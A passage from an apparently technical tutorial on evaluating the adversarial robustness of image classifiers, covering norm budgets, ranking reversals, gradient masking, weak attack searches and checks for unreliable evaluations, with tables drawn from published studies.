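The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible within the budget. Under ℓ∞, the best change is the FGSM step, which gains ε|gᵢ| at each pixel and ε‖g‖₁ in total. Under ℓ₂, the sum equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its maximum of ε‖g‖₂ when δ has length ε and points along g. Under ℓ₁, each unit of change at pixel i gains at most |gᵢ|, so the best attack puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ| and gains ε‖g‖∞.

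All three cases follow one rule:

largest gain over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ are duals of each other because 1/∞ counts as 0. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) use this rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to link a network's vulnerability to the size of its gradients.

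In the four-input example of the previous section, the score is 0.125, and the gradient's ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms are 2, about 1.118 and 0.75. Dividing the score by the ℓ₁ norm gives the ℓ∞ threshold, 0.0625, and dividing it by the ℓ₂ norm gives the ℓ₂ threshold, about 0.112, both already found in that section. Dividing it by the ℓ∞ norm gives the ℓ₁ threshold, about 0.167.

The rule is exact for a linear model and an approximation for a network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks trained with several methods and many regularisation strengths. The share of images whose label PGD could change followed the average gradient norm almost perfectly for every training method. But their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 steps out of 255. At 8 steps, curvature can cause larger errors in the prediction.

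### One feature, two directions

Take an encoder that compresses 784 pixels as far as possible, to a single feature z = u·x, where the weight vector u has length 1. One version is dense, with all 784 weights equal to 1/28. The other is sparse, with four weights of 0.5 and the rest zero. Both vectors have length 1, since 784 × (1/28)² = 1 and 4 × 0.5² = 1. The dual norm shows how far an attacker can move z in each case:

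| Budget | Dense direction | Sparse direction |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| ℓ₂ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ₁ = 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.05 |
| ℓ₀ = 3 pixels, each by up to 1 | 0.107 | 1.5 |

Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from the head's boundary along z. The ℓ∞ attacker then fools only the dense encoder, and the attacker who may rewrite three pixels fools only the sparse one. Both encoders have k = 1, so the number of features cannot explain either result.

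Adding features does not necessarily make a classifier easier to attack. Suppose an encoder has 20 sparse features, each with weights of 0.5 on four pixels that no other feature uses, and the head adds them up with equal weights of 1/√20. The score then depends on 80 pixels, each with a weight of about 0.112. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.89, compared with 2.8 for the single dense feature. For any linear encoder z = Bx with a score w·z, the attacker's best gain is ε‖Bᵀw‖_q, so k matters only through its effect on Bᵀw, the direction that the encoder and head produce together. Sparse principal component analysis looks for directions with few non-zero weights, which is an advantage under ℓ∞ but a disadvantage under ℓ₀.

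### Converting one budget into another

A change that moves each of the d inputs by ε has an ℓ₂ length of ε√d. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST therefore permits a length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, whereas the usual ℓ₂ budget is 0.5.

Benchmarks use these customary budgets side by side, although they are not equally strict. For each budget that Scionis and colleagues list, the next table gives the change per colour value that would use up the whole budget if the attacker changed every value equally. The ImageNet figures assume images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values.

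| Data | Norm | Customary budget | Even change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₁ | 12 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ₁ | 40 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂ | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 |

The ℓ₂ budgets of 0.5 and 3.0 allow nearly the same change per input value, despite their different sizes. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, makes such budgets comparable by dividing every ℓ₂ length by the square root of the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose the general conversion ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), where d is that number. It keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio the same across norms and image sizes, so it might correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

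The conversion does not make two threat models equivalent. An ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 each allow some changes that the other does not. For example, the ℓ₂ limit lets the attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit does not allow. A proof of robustness up to an ℓ₂ length of 1.74 would cover every change of up to 8/255 per value, but a proof for 8/255 under ℓ∞ guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ₂ length of 0.031.

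The effect of a given ε also depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues report that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They also report that the median ℓ₂ distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits an ℓ₂ change of up to 8.4, which is nearly as large. The digit still stays legible because redrawing a stroke requires turning black pixels white, which an attacker cannot do by changing each pixel by at most 0.3.

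Evaluators can also set the wrong perturbation size by overlooking that many programs normalise the data before the network receives it. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, normalisation divided pixel values by about 0.2, so a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, became about 0.16. An evaluator who enters 0.031 after this step tests about a fifth of the intended budget.

### Results that no model can achieve

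At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The model must give this rectangle one label. If the test set has ten equally common classes, that label is correct for 10% of the images, so robust accuracy is at most 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this argument to check attacks. If an evaluation reports 40% robust accuracy at that budget, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images, even though the grey rectangle would have worked for them and can be produced without computing a gradient.

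Because the grey image has lost its true label, the test does not measure whether a model is robust in a useful sense. It is valuable because the right answer is known beforehand. The same reasoning limits the size of the smallest adversarial change under ℓ₂, since every image lies within 0.5√d of grey, a distance of 14 on MNIST. The median distance to a differently labelled digit, which is less than 9, gives a stricter limit. An evaluation that reports a larger median for its smallest adversarial changes must be wrong, because an attacker could have substituted the other digit.

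*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) points out an impossible figure in the published evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers. According to that evaluation, attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.0, twice the entire pixel range. At a budget of 1.0, an attacker can already replace any image with any other. An attack designed for AI-Guardian made the model output the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time at a budget of 0.25, and reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

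Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack's success rate never falls as ε grows and that it reaches 100% once ε is large enough. An evaluator testing a 20-feature encoder can run both checks in an afternoon. Classifier accuracy that levels off well above chance would be a reason to distrust every figure at smaller ε too.

### Does a larger image make a model easier to attack?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear score shifts in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this by pointing out that the typical weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights of about 1/√d, to keep signals equally strong from layer to layer. The absolute values of these weights add up to about √d, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed ε can shift the output by an amount that grows with √d. For example, the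 784 weights of 1/28 in the dense direction above add up to 28.

They then prove a similar result for deep networks, in which

‖∇ₓL‖_q grows like d^(1/q − 1/2)

Multiplying by the converted budget ε∞ · d^(1/p) gives d an exponent of 1/p + 1/q − 1/2, which is always 1/2 because 1/p + 1/q = 1. Vulnerability therefore grows with √d under every one of these norms, as long as the budget allows the same change per pixel.

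The proof assumes that the network's weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and that they are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron. It also assumes that each neuron's activation function switches off half its inputs regardless of the weights, and that the paths to the output are similar for every pixel. Networks roughly satisfy these conditions before training but not afterwards, and the theorems do not cover residual networks, a very common design.

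To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained one network per size, all with the same number of parameters. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32. Vulnerability rose with the norm. Adversarial training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

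Copied pixels add no information, so the images cannot be the cause of the vulnerability. A classifier that first averaged each block of copies would be exactly as robust under ℓ∞ as one that received the original images, because no average can change by more than ε. The averaging step is an encoder that reduces 196,608 numbers to 3,072, and here it would help. It is less clear that shrinking helps when the images contain real detail. On a 12-class selection of ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness at the full 256 pixels per side than on reduced versions.

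In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, reducing high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. They measured the size of each perturbation by its ℓ₂ norm and attacked many kinds of network, including some with added defenses. Adversarial examples consistently became easier to construct as resolution increased.

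They also examined a theoretical explanation that places the blame on high-dimensional space itself. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers any classifier that assigns a class to less than half of the space of possible images. It states that the probability that an image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ₂ distance ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space. For 784 pixels and ε = 2.8, the subtracted term is about U × 10⁻¹². If the images of a class were spread evenly over the whole space, U would be 1, and practically every image would have an adversarial example. But suppose the class only ever used 96% of each pixel's range. U would then be 0.96⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 8 × 10¹³, and the lower limit would be negative and so tell us nothing.

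Real classes are far more concentrated than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the region a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution grows, so the theorem's conclusion does not carry over to photographs. They leave open whether this trend comes from the way geometry and data interact or from the networks. The copied-pixel experiment suggests that it comes from the networks, at least for ordinary training.

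All these results concern d, the number of inputs, rather than k, the length of the feature vector. An evaluator who shrinks the images and the feature vector together cannot attribute a difference in robustness to the shorter feature vector.

### A single budget can put models in the wrong order

Suppose every test image of model A has its nearest adversarial example at a distance of 0.4. For model B, this distance is 0.1 for half the images and 1 for the other half. At ε = 0.3, model A has a robust accuracy of 100% and model B has 50%. At ε = 0.5, model A has 0% and model B still has 50%. A plot of robust accuracy against ε shows this reversal, but a table column for a single ε does not.

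Scionis and colleagues found crossings of this kind among 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. In one pair of CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 was 70.3% for one model and 58.9% for the other, but their order reversed at larger budgets. When AutoAttack ranked the CIFAR-10 models at ten different ℓ₂ budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. Some movement is expected, since the ranking approaches the order of clean accuracy at very small ε. Under ℓ∞, the researchers observed only one pair whose curves crossed beyond the customary budget.

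A minimum-distance attack produces such a curve from a single set of runs, whereas an attack with a fixed budget needs a new run for every ε. The curve can be summarized as a single number. *RoBIC* uses the half-distortion, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. Scionis and colleagues instead divide the area under a model's curve by the area under a best curve, which uses, for each image, the distance from the model that needs the largest perturbation. The two models whose curves cross then score 59.5% and 60.4%, with the higher score going to the model that is less accurate at ε = 0.5. This score depends on which models are in the pool, and it doesn't show whether a model's strength lies at small or large budgets.

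The range of ε also has to be chosen carefully. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets it using an adversarially trained reference model. The minimum is the largest ε at which that model, under attack, is still about as accurate as an ordinary model on unaltered images. The maximum is the smallest ε at which the reference model's accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognise the images. The values in between double at each step.

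A range chosen this way would be too high for many encoders without adversarial training. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack pushes nearly all models that lack adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy. The study relied on FGSM and PGD partly because AutoAttack succeeded too often to be informative. Weaker attacks spread the scores out again, but the differences may reflect how well the attack happened to work on each model. Lowering ε also spreads the scores out, without weakening the search for adversarial examples.

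Curves can also save computing time. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking a new model with little computation. If its curve already lies below the one that a full-strength attack found for an established model, the evaluator can stop, because more computation can only lower it further. In their example, the evaluator could stop after 4,000 passes through the model instead of 12,000. The established model's curve is also an upper estimate, so a better attack could still change which model looks more robust.

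### Rankings differ between norms

The same study attacked every model under all four norms, including those for which its developers had not prepared it. Here are five of the CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracy in per cent at the customary budgets:

| Norm used in adversarial training | ℓ₁ = 12 | ℓ₂ = 0.5 | ℓ∞ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| ℓ₂ | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| ℓ₁ | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
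| ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ together | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| ℓ₀ | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The first of these models ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ by the area under its curve, but 16th under ℓ₂ and 14th under ℓ₁. The last one ranks first under ℓ₀ but is nearly useless under the three norms in the table. These networks also differ in other ways, so the cleanest comparison is between the ℓ₂ model in the table and another from the same developers, with the same architecture but ℓ∞ training. The ℓ∞ version scores 57.4% under ℓ∞, against 44.0% for the ℓ₂ version, but only 4.4% under ℓ₁, against 43.6%.

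Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that protection against one norm also protects against others. Their evidence came from penalties and attacks based on ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, at small budgets. The table is consistent with that evidence, since the first model does reasonably well under ℓ₂, but the protection does not extend to ℓ₁. An ℓ∞ result alone is therefore weak support for a claim that an encoder is generally robust.

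Attack quality also varies with the norm. On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had set aside for testing, their combination of minimum-distance attacks found a robust accuracy averaging 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's under ℓ₂, but 0.2 points higher under ℓ∞, the norm on which most past work has concentrated. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that two earlier attacks limited to a few pixels often failed on defended models, whereas a new one succeeded on close to 100% of images with changes up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller. Before then, a model could easily have looked robust to sparse changes because nobody had a good sparse attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot fairly assess a model whose gradients are misleading, because all their attacks follow gradients.

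*Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) describes a failure that could not be predicted from any of these rankings. Amerehi and Healy compute an ordinary FGSM perturbation and transform it slightly before adding it to the image. Models that rate as robust under AutoAttack and withstand plain FGSM are vulnerable to the transformed version. If the transformed perturbation stays within the original budget, AutoAttack overestimated the models' robust accuracy. If it exceeds the budget, the models failed outside the threat model they were rated under, which still shows how narrow the rating is. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat model.

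### Budgets set on the features

Limits on how far the attacker can move z, rather than the pixels, are not comparable between encoders, because the scale of z is arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves the logits unchanged for every input. The classifier still has exactly the same adversarial examples, but all distances between feature vectors are ten times larger.

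In the worked example, the features (0.2, 0.1) lie about 0.158 from the boundary, so an attacker who may move z by 0.5 can change the answer. After the rescaling, the distance is 1.58 and a move of 0.5 is too small. The model seems to have become robust, but a change of just over 0.0625 per input still fools it. Standardising the overall scale does not fix this, because one can still stretch each feature separately, or mix the features with any invertible matrix, and undo the operation in the head.

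Another difficulty is that the effect of an ℓ₂ limit depends on the number of features. A perturbation of size r, spread evenly over k features, moves each of them by r/√k, so under the same limit each feature of a 200-dimensional encoder moves about a third as far as each feature of a 20-dimensional one. A region around z may also contain vectors that no permitted image produces, and an error at such a vector is not an adversarial example.

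The budget therefore has to stay on the input, where both encoders receive the same images. To measure how much an attack disturbs each model internally, an evaluator can divide the drop in the correct class's lead by its lead before the attack. In the worked example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2 from 0.125, a ratio of 1.6, and any ratio above 1 means an error. Rescaling the features or multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The rise in cross-entropy is unsuitable because it depends on the scale of the logits.

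## Why can an attack fail on a model that is not robust?

An attack can miss adversarial examples because the model's gradients do not lead to them, which is called gradient masking, or because the tester ran too weak a search. In both cases the adversarial examples still exist, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. More computation can fix a weak search but usually does little against masked gradients.

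### How gradients become useless

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model stated for each defence. Without added adversarial training, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

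Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from how a defence is built. They distinguish three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A gradient is shattered when part of the model has no usable derivative. Suppose the encoder in the four-input example rounds each feature to one decimal place. A rounded value is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM returns the input unchanged. But subtracting 0.1 from every input still moves the features from (0.2, 0.1) to (0, −0.1) and changes the answer from A to B. An attacker can recover the gradient by rounding in the forward pass but not in the backward pass.

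A jagged loss function can also make a gradient-based attack fail. The network with the gradient-disrupting activation function, on which Square Attack did well, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept, which makes the loss jump. The gradient exists, but it describes the loss only very close to the current point.

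Stochastic gradients come from models that add noise or randomly transform the input, including the stochastic encoders of information bottleneck models. Suppose the true derivative for one pixel is 0.25 and each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run then gives the right sign only about 60% of the time, while the average of 25 runs does so about 89% of the time.

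Vanishing and exploding gradients often occur in defences that pass the input through a network repeatedly, because the repeated passes amount to one extremely deep network. Saturation can make gradients vanish in a shallow network too. For example, a feature computed as tanh(50a) is nearly constant at 1 or −1 unless a is close to zero, so its derivative is nearly zero for most inputs.

In a classifier with an encoder and a head, the input gradient is J(x)ᵀ∇_zL, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder and z is its output. The gradient is masked if either factor is zero. If the head or the loss makes ∇_zL zero, a different loss may restore the gradient. If every encoder feature is saturated, J(x) is zero, and no loss computed from the logits can restore the gradient.

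Saturation can more easily remove the whole gradient in a narrow encoder. If each feature had an independent 80% chance of being saturated at a given image, a two-feature encoder would have no gradient for 64% of the images, and a 20-feature encoder for only about 1%. The narrower encoder would then look far more robust under PGD, even if both had equally many adversarial examples.

Training can also produce masking unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained on FGSM examples may learn gradients that point in a useless direction around each image. It then withstands FGSM but remains vulnerable to other attacks, so they advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

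### Multiplying the logits by 1,000

Suppose a trained network gives an image the logits 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are then about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class, so the three derivatives are about −0.45, 0.33 and 0.12. These derivatives give FGSM a clear direction in which to change the image.

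Now multiply all the network's logits by 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same for every possible image, so the new network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the old one. But the margin of 0.5 between the top two classes has become 500, and the second class's probability is now e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and rounds the first class's probability to 1. All three derivatives are now zero, and FGSM returns

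x + ε · sign(0) = x

If every correctly labelled test image had an original margin of at least 0.5, FGSM would change none of them, so the measured robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy at every ε. PGD would do little better than its random starting points alone, because it would have no gradient to follow unless it started close to a boundary.

The gradient fails in two stages as the margin grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 above a margin of about 17, so the gradient still raises the wrong logit but no longer lowers the correct one. At a margin of about 100, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and the whole gradient vanishes. 64-bit arithmetic can represent e⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the scaled network would stay in the first stage, where its gradient is nonzero but does not lower the correct logit.

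The difference-of-logits ratio avoids the problem because it ignores the scale of the logits. Its value is about −0.33 for both networks and its gradient is also the same, so an attack takes the same steps on both. If a step changes the original logits to 2.2, 2.3 and 1.0, it changes the scaled ones to 2,200, 2,300 and 1,000, and both networks make the same mistake. (The plain margin would also work for FGSM, because the sign function discards the factor of 1,000.)

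Croce and Hein found that this problem made cross-entropy fail on their network with very large logits, where almost every entry of the loss's gradient was exactly zero. When they divided the logits by factors of up to 1,000 before computing the loss, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 79.12% when the attack used cross-entropy and 40.07% when it used the logit margin. They also corrected cross-entropy by dividing the logits by the current gap between the top two, then multiplying them by a factor chosen at each step to minimise numerical error. With a factor of 1, the scaled logits in the example would become 5, 4 and 2. The corrected loss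 reduced the network's accuracy to 40.12%.

On the other CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the repair lowered the measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to smaller numerical errors, but rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class, which could explain part of the drop. For one network, accuracy was still 47.05% with the repaired loss, compared with 39.76% under AutoAttack, so numerical error was not the main obstacle there.

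### When the search is too weak

An attack can fail even when the gradients are sound if its steps are too few or too small. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel by at most 5/255 from its starting point, which may leave much of the permitted region out of reach. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-examined a defence whose developers had tested it with ten steps of PGD. The defence's accuracy was 48% under that attack and 0% after 100 steps.

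No single number of steps is enough for every attack. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that some models have required a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. They also report that random starting points can reduce the perturbation needed by 10%, and that at least ten starts are effective.

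An attack designed for another norm wastes part of its budget. In the four-input example, an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.12 can change the answer by stepping along the gradient, which requires a length of about 0.112. A sign step based on the same gradient makes changes of equal size to all four inputs and requires a length of 0.125, so it fails.

Programming errors can also cause a successful attack to be recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of its search even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. In the published evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this happened for 33% of the images.

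### What the standard checks can detect

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success, random sampling finds adversarial examples, and a larger perturbation budget does not increase success. Carlini and colleagues include these in a longer list, along with checks on restarts and the number of steps. Most of the checks compare two searches when the tester knows in advance which should do better.

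An iterative attack should beat a single step because it can take the same step and then continue. If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a local peak or contains an error. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step, since it should keep moving in the attacker's favour. Comparing the two attacks cannot detect masking that disables both, as on the scaled network, where FGSM and PGD would fail about equally.

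A black-box attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose gradient masking that a gradient-based attack cannot overcome. For example, on Croce and Hein's network with very large logits, Square Attack fooled the model far more often than APGD with cross-entropy did. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even when only the black-box attack succeeds on some images.

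A failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attack itself may be poor. Transfer attacks, for example, create adversarial examples on a substitute model and then try them on the target. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report in *RobustBlack* that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Using robust networks as substitutes raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average, so the outcome also depends on the choice of substitute.

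Randomised models are difficult for black-box attacks too. On one such CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 78.61% under the black-box Square Attack and 48.81% under white-box APGD with cross-entropy. The white-box attack was stronger, as expected, but the comparison could not show whether random gradients still weakened it.

Random search is a simpler version of the same check. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points around an image. If any of these points fools the classifier after the gradient-based attack has failed, the attack missed an adversarial example. Finding none is only weak evidence of robustness, because adversarial examples are usually too rare for random sampling to hit.

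Raising the budget reveals severe masking. On the scaled network, FGSM would give the same accuracy at every ε, even at the budget where an attack could turn every image the same plain grey and no classifier could tell them apart. Accuracy that falls to zero doesn't rule out partial masking, because a partly masked attack also gets stronger as its budget grows and may only need a larger ε than a good attack would.

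Running the attack with more restarts or more steps can show that the search was incomplete. If accuracy falls from 60% with one start to 52% with ten and 47% with fifty, the tester has no reason to stop at fifty. If accuracy stays at 60%, the result is less informative, because the scaled network would also show no drop.

Carlini and colleagues call their full list neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, because some of the strongest defences had not satisfied every item and an ineffective defence could satisfy them all. But an attack that fails one of these comparisons has missed adversarial examples that another search found or that must exist. An attack must therefore pass every comparison the tester runs before anyone can trust its estimate, though passing does not show that the estimate is accurate.

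### Indicators that use the attack's own path

Pintor and colleagues look for failures by examining the gradients and how the search progresses, and they propose six indicators. The third column of the table lists a kind of failure that each would miss.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | A non-zero gradient that points the wrong way |
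| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.001 | A loss that is smooth nearby but misleading further away |
| Silent success | The search passes through an adversarial example but ends at a harmless point | Adversarial examples that the search never reaches |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | A search that has settled at a poor local optimum |
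| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | A weak attack made directly on the real model |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | An attack that succeeds only with an unnecessarily large perturbation |

The indicators also suggest remedies, such as more steps or a different step size for incomplete optimisation, and averaged gradients for unstable predictions. The last two indicators usually require a new loss or a better substitute model, which Pintor and colleagues could not automate.

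Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under the original attack, under APGD with each of two losses, and under their repaired version of the original attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
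|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation that saturates the last layer | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation function that disrupts gradients | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Network with a rejection class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

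The distillation result is an example of the logit-scaling problem in a real defence. Cross-entropy fails because the last layer is saturated, but a loss computed from the logits succeeds. The DLR has problems too, because the network in the last row gives nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, which makes the DLR's denominator extremely small. No single standard loss was reliable for all seven defences.

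The experiment gives stronger evidence that the indicators detect known failures than that they would detect new ones. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already shown that their evaluations were wrong. The indicators gave no warnings for two soundly evaluated networks, one of them adversarially trained. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can show that certain known faults are absent but not that a program has no faults.

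A warning does not show how far an estimate is from the truth, either. On five of six recently published robust networks, APGD failed on two to five of the ten images tested, even with no limit on the perturbation. Newer attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for such publicly ranked networks only slightly, so the warning need not mean a large error at 8/255. The sixth network is more worrying because it kept 90% accuracy at 8/255 and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images.

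### A defence that passes the five-point checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of masking might not cover every case, but some researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) provide a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Their example is a defence that Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, had introduced. It adds random noise to a network's weights or activations:

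ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is a weight or activation, and η is Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of the values in that layer. The network learns the noise strength α during adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues reported greater robustness to FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two kinds of black-box attack.

Popovic and colleagues tested the defence on ResNet-50, a convolutional image network that they trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer that they fine-tuned on all 1,000. The baselines were the same networks with adversarial training but no noise. Every attack had five restarts, and PGD took ten steps. For the noisy networks, they also ran versions of FGSM and PGD that averaged the gradient at each step over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S.

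The table gives percentage accuracy for the baselines and for the version of the defence that uses one noise strength per layer of weights. The baselines are deterministic, so averaging would not change their results.

| Network and budget | Noise | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | No | 72.24 | – | 65.44 | – |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | Yes | 77.60 | 71.30 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
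| ResNet-50, 4/255 | No | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Yes | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | No | 53.27 | – | 42.33 | – |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | Yes | 58.06 | 54.40 | 44.84 | 40.60 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | No | 39.98 | – | 27.24 | – |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | Yes | 47.12 | 41.56 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, noise seems to make ResNet-50 almost ten percentage points more robust. When the attack averages its gradients, the noisy network is more than six points less robust than the baseline. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, varying where they added noise and how they shared α. Every network was more robust than its baseline under ordinary PGD but less robust under averaged PGD.

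The checklist does not detect this because the noise weakens the gradients without making them useless. All the gradient-based attacks lose strength together, so they stay in the expected order, and PGD still beats FGSM on every network in the table. There is also no reason to expect a larger budget to stop helping. Popovic and colleagues relied on Rakin and colleagues' own evaluation for the claim that the defence passes all five checks, and did not rerun the full checklist on their ImageNet networks. But their accuracy figures show directly that the apparent gain disappears under a better attack.

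Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist, but these attacks can still fail if the search is weak. Under averaged FGSM, seven of the 16 noisy networks still looked more robust than their baselines, including all six transformers. Only the ten-step search with averaged gradients showed that the noise had made them less robust.

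## What makes an attack adaptive, and how much does it change the result?

An attack is adaptive when someone designs it for a particular model, using knowledge of how that model works. Popovic and colleagues, for example, averaged gradients because they knew that their networks added random noise. On a deterministic network, the same averaging would change nothing. "Adaptive" therefore describes how someone arrived at an attack on a given model, not the algorithm itself.

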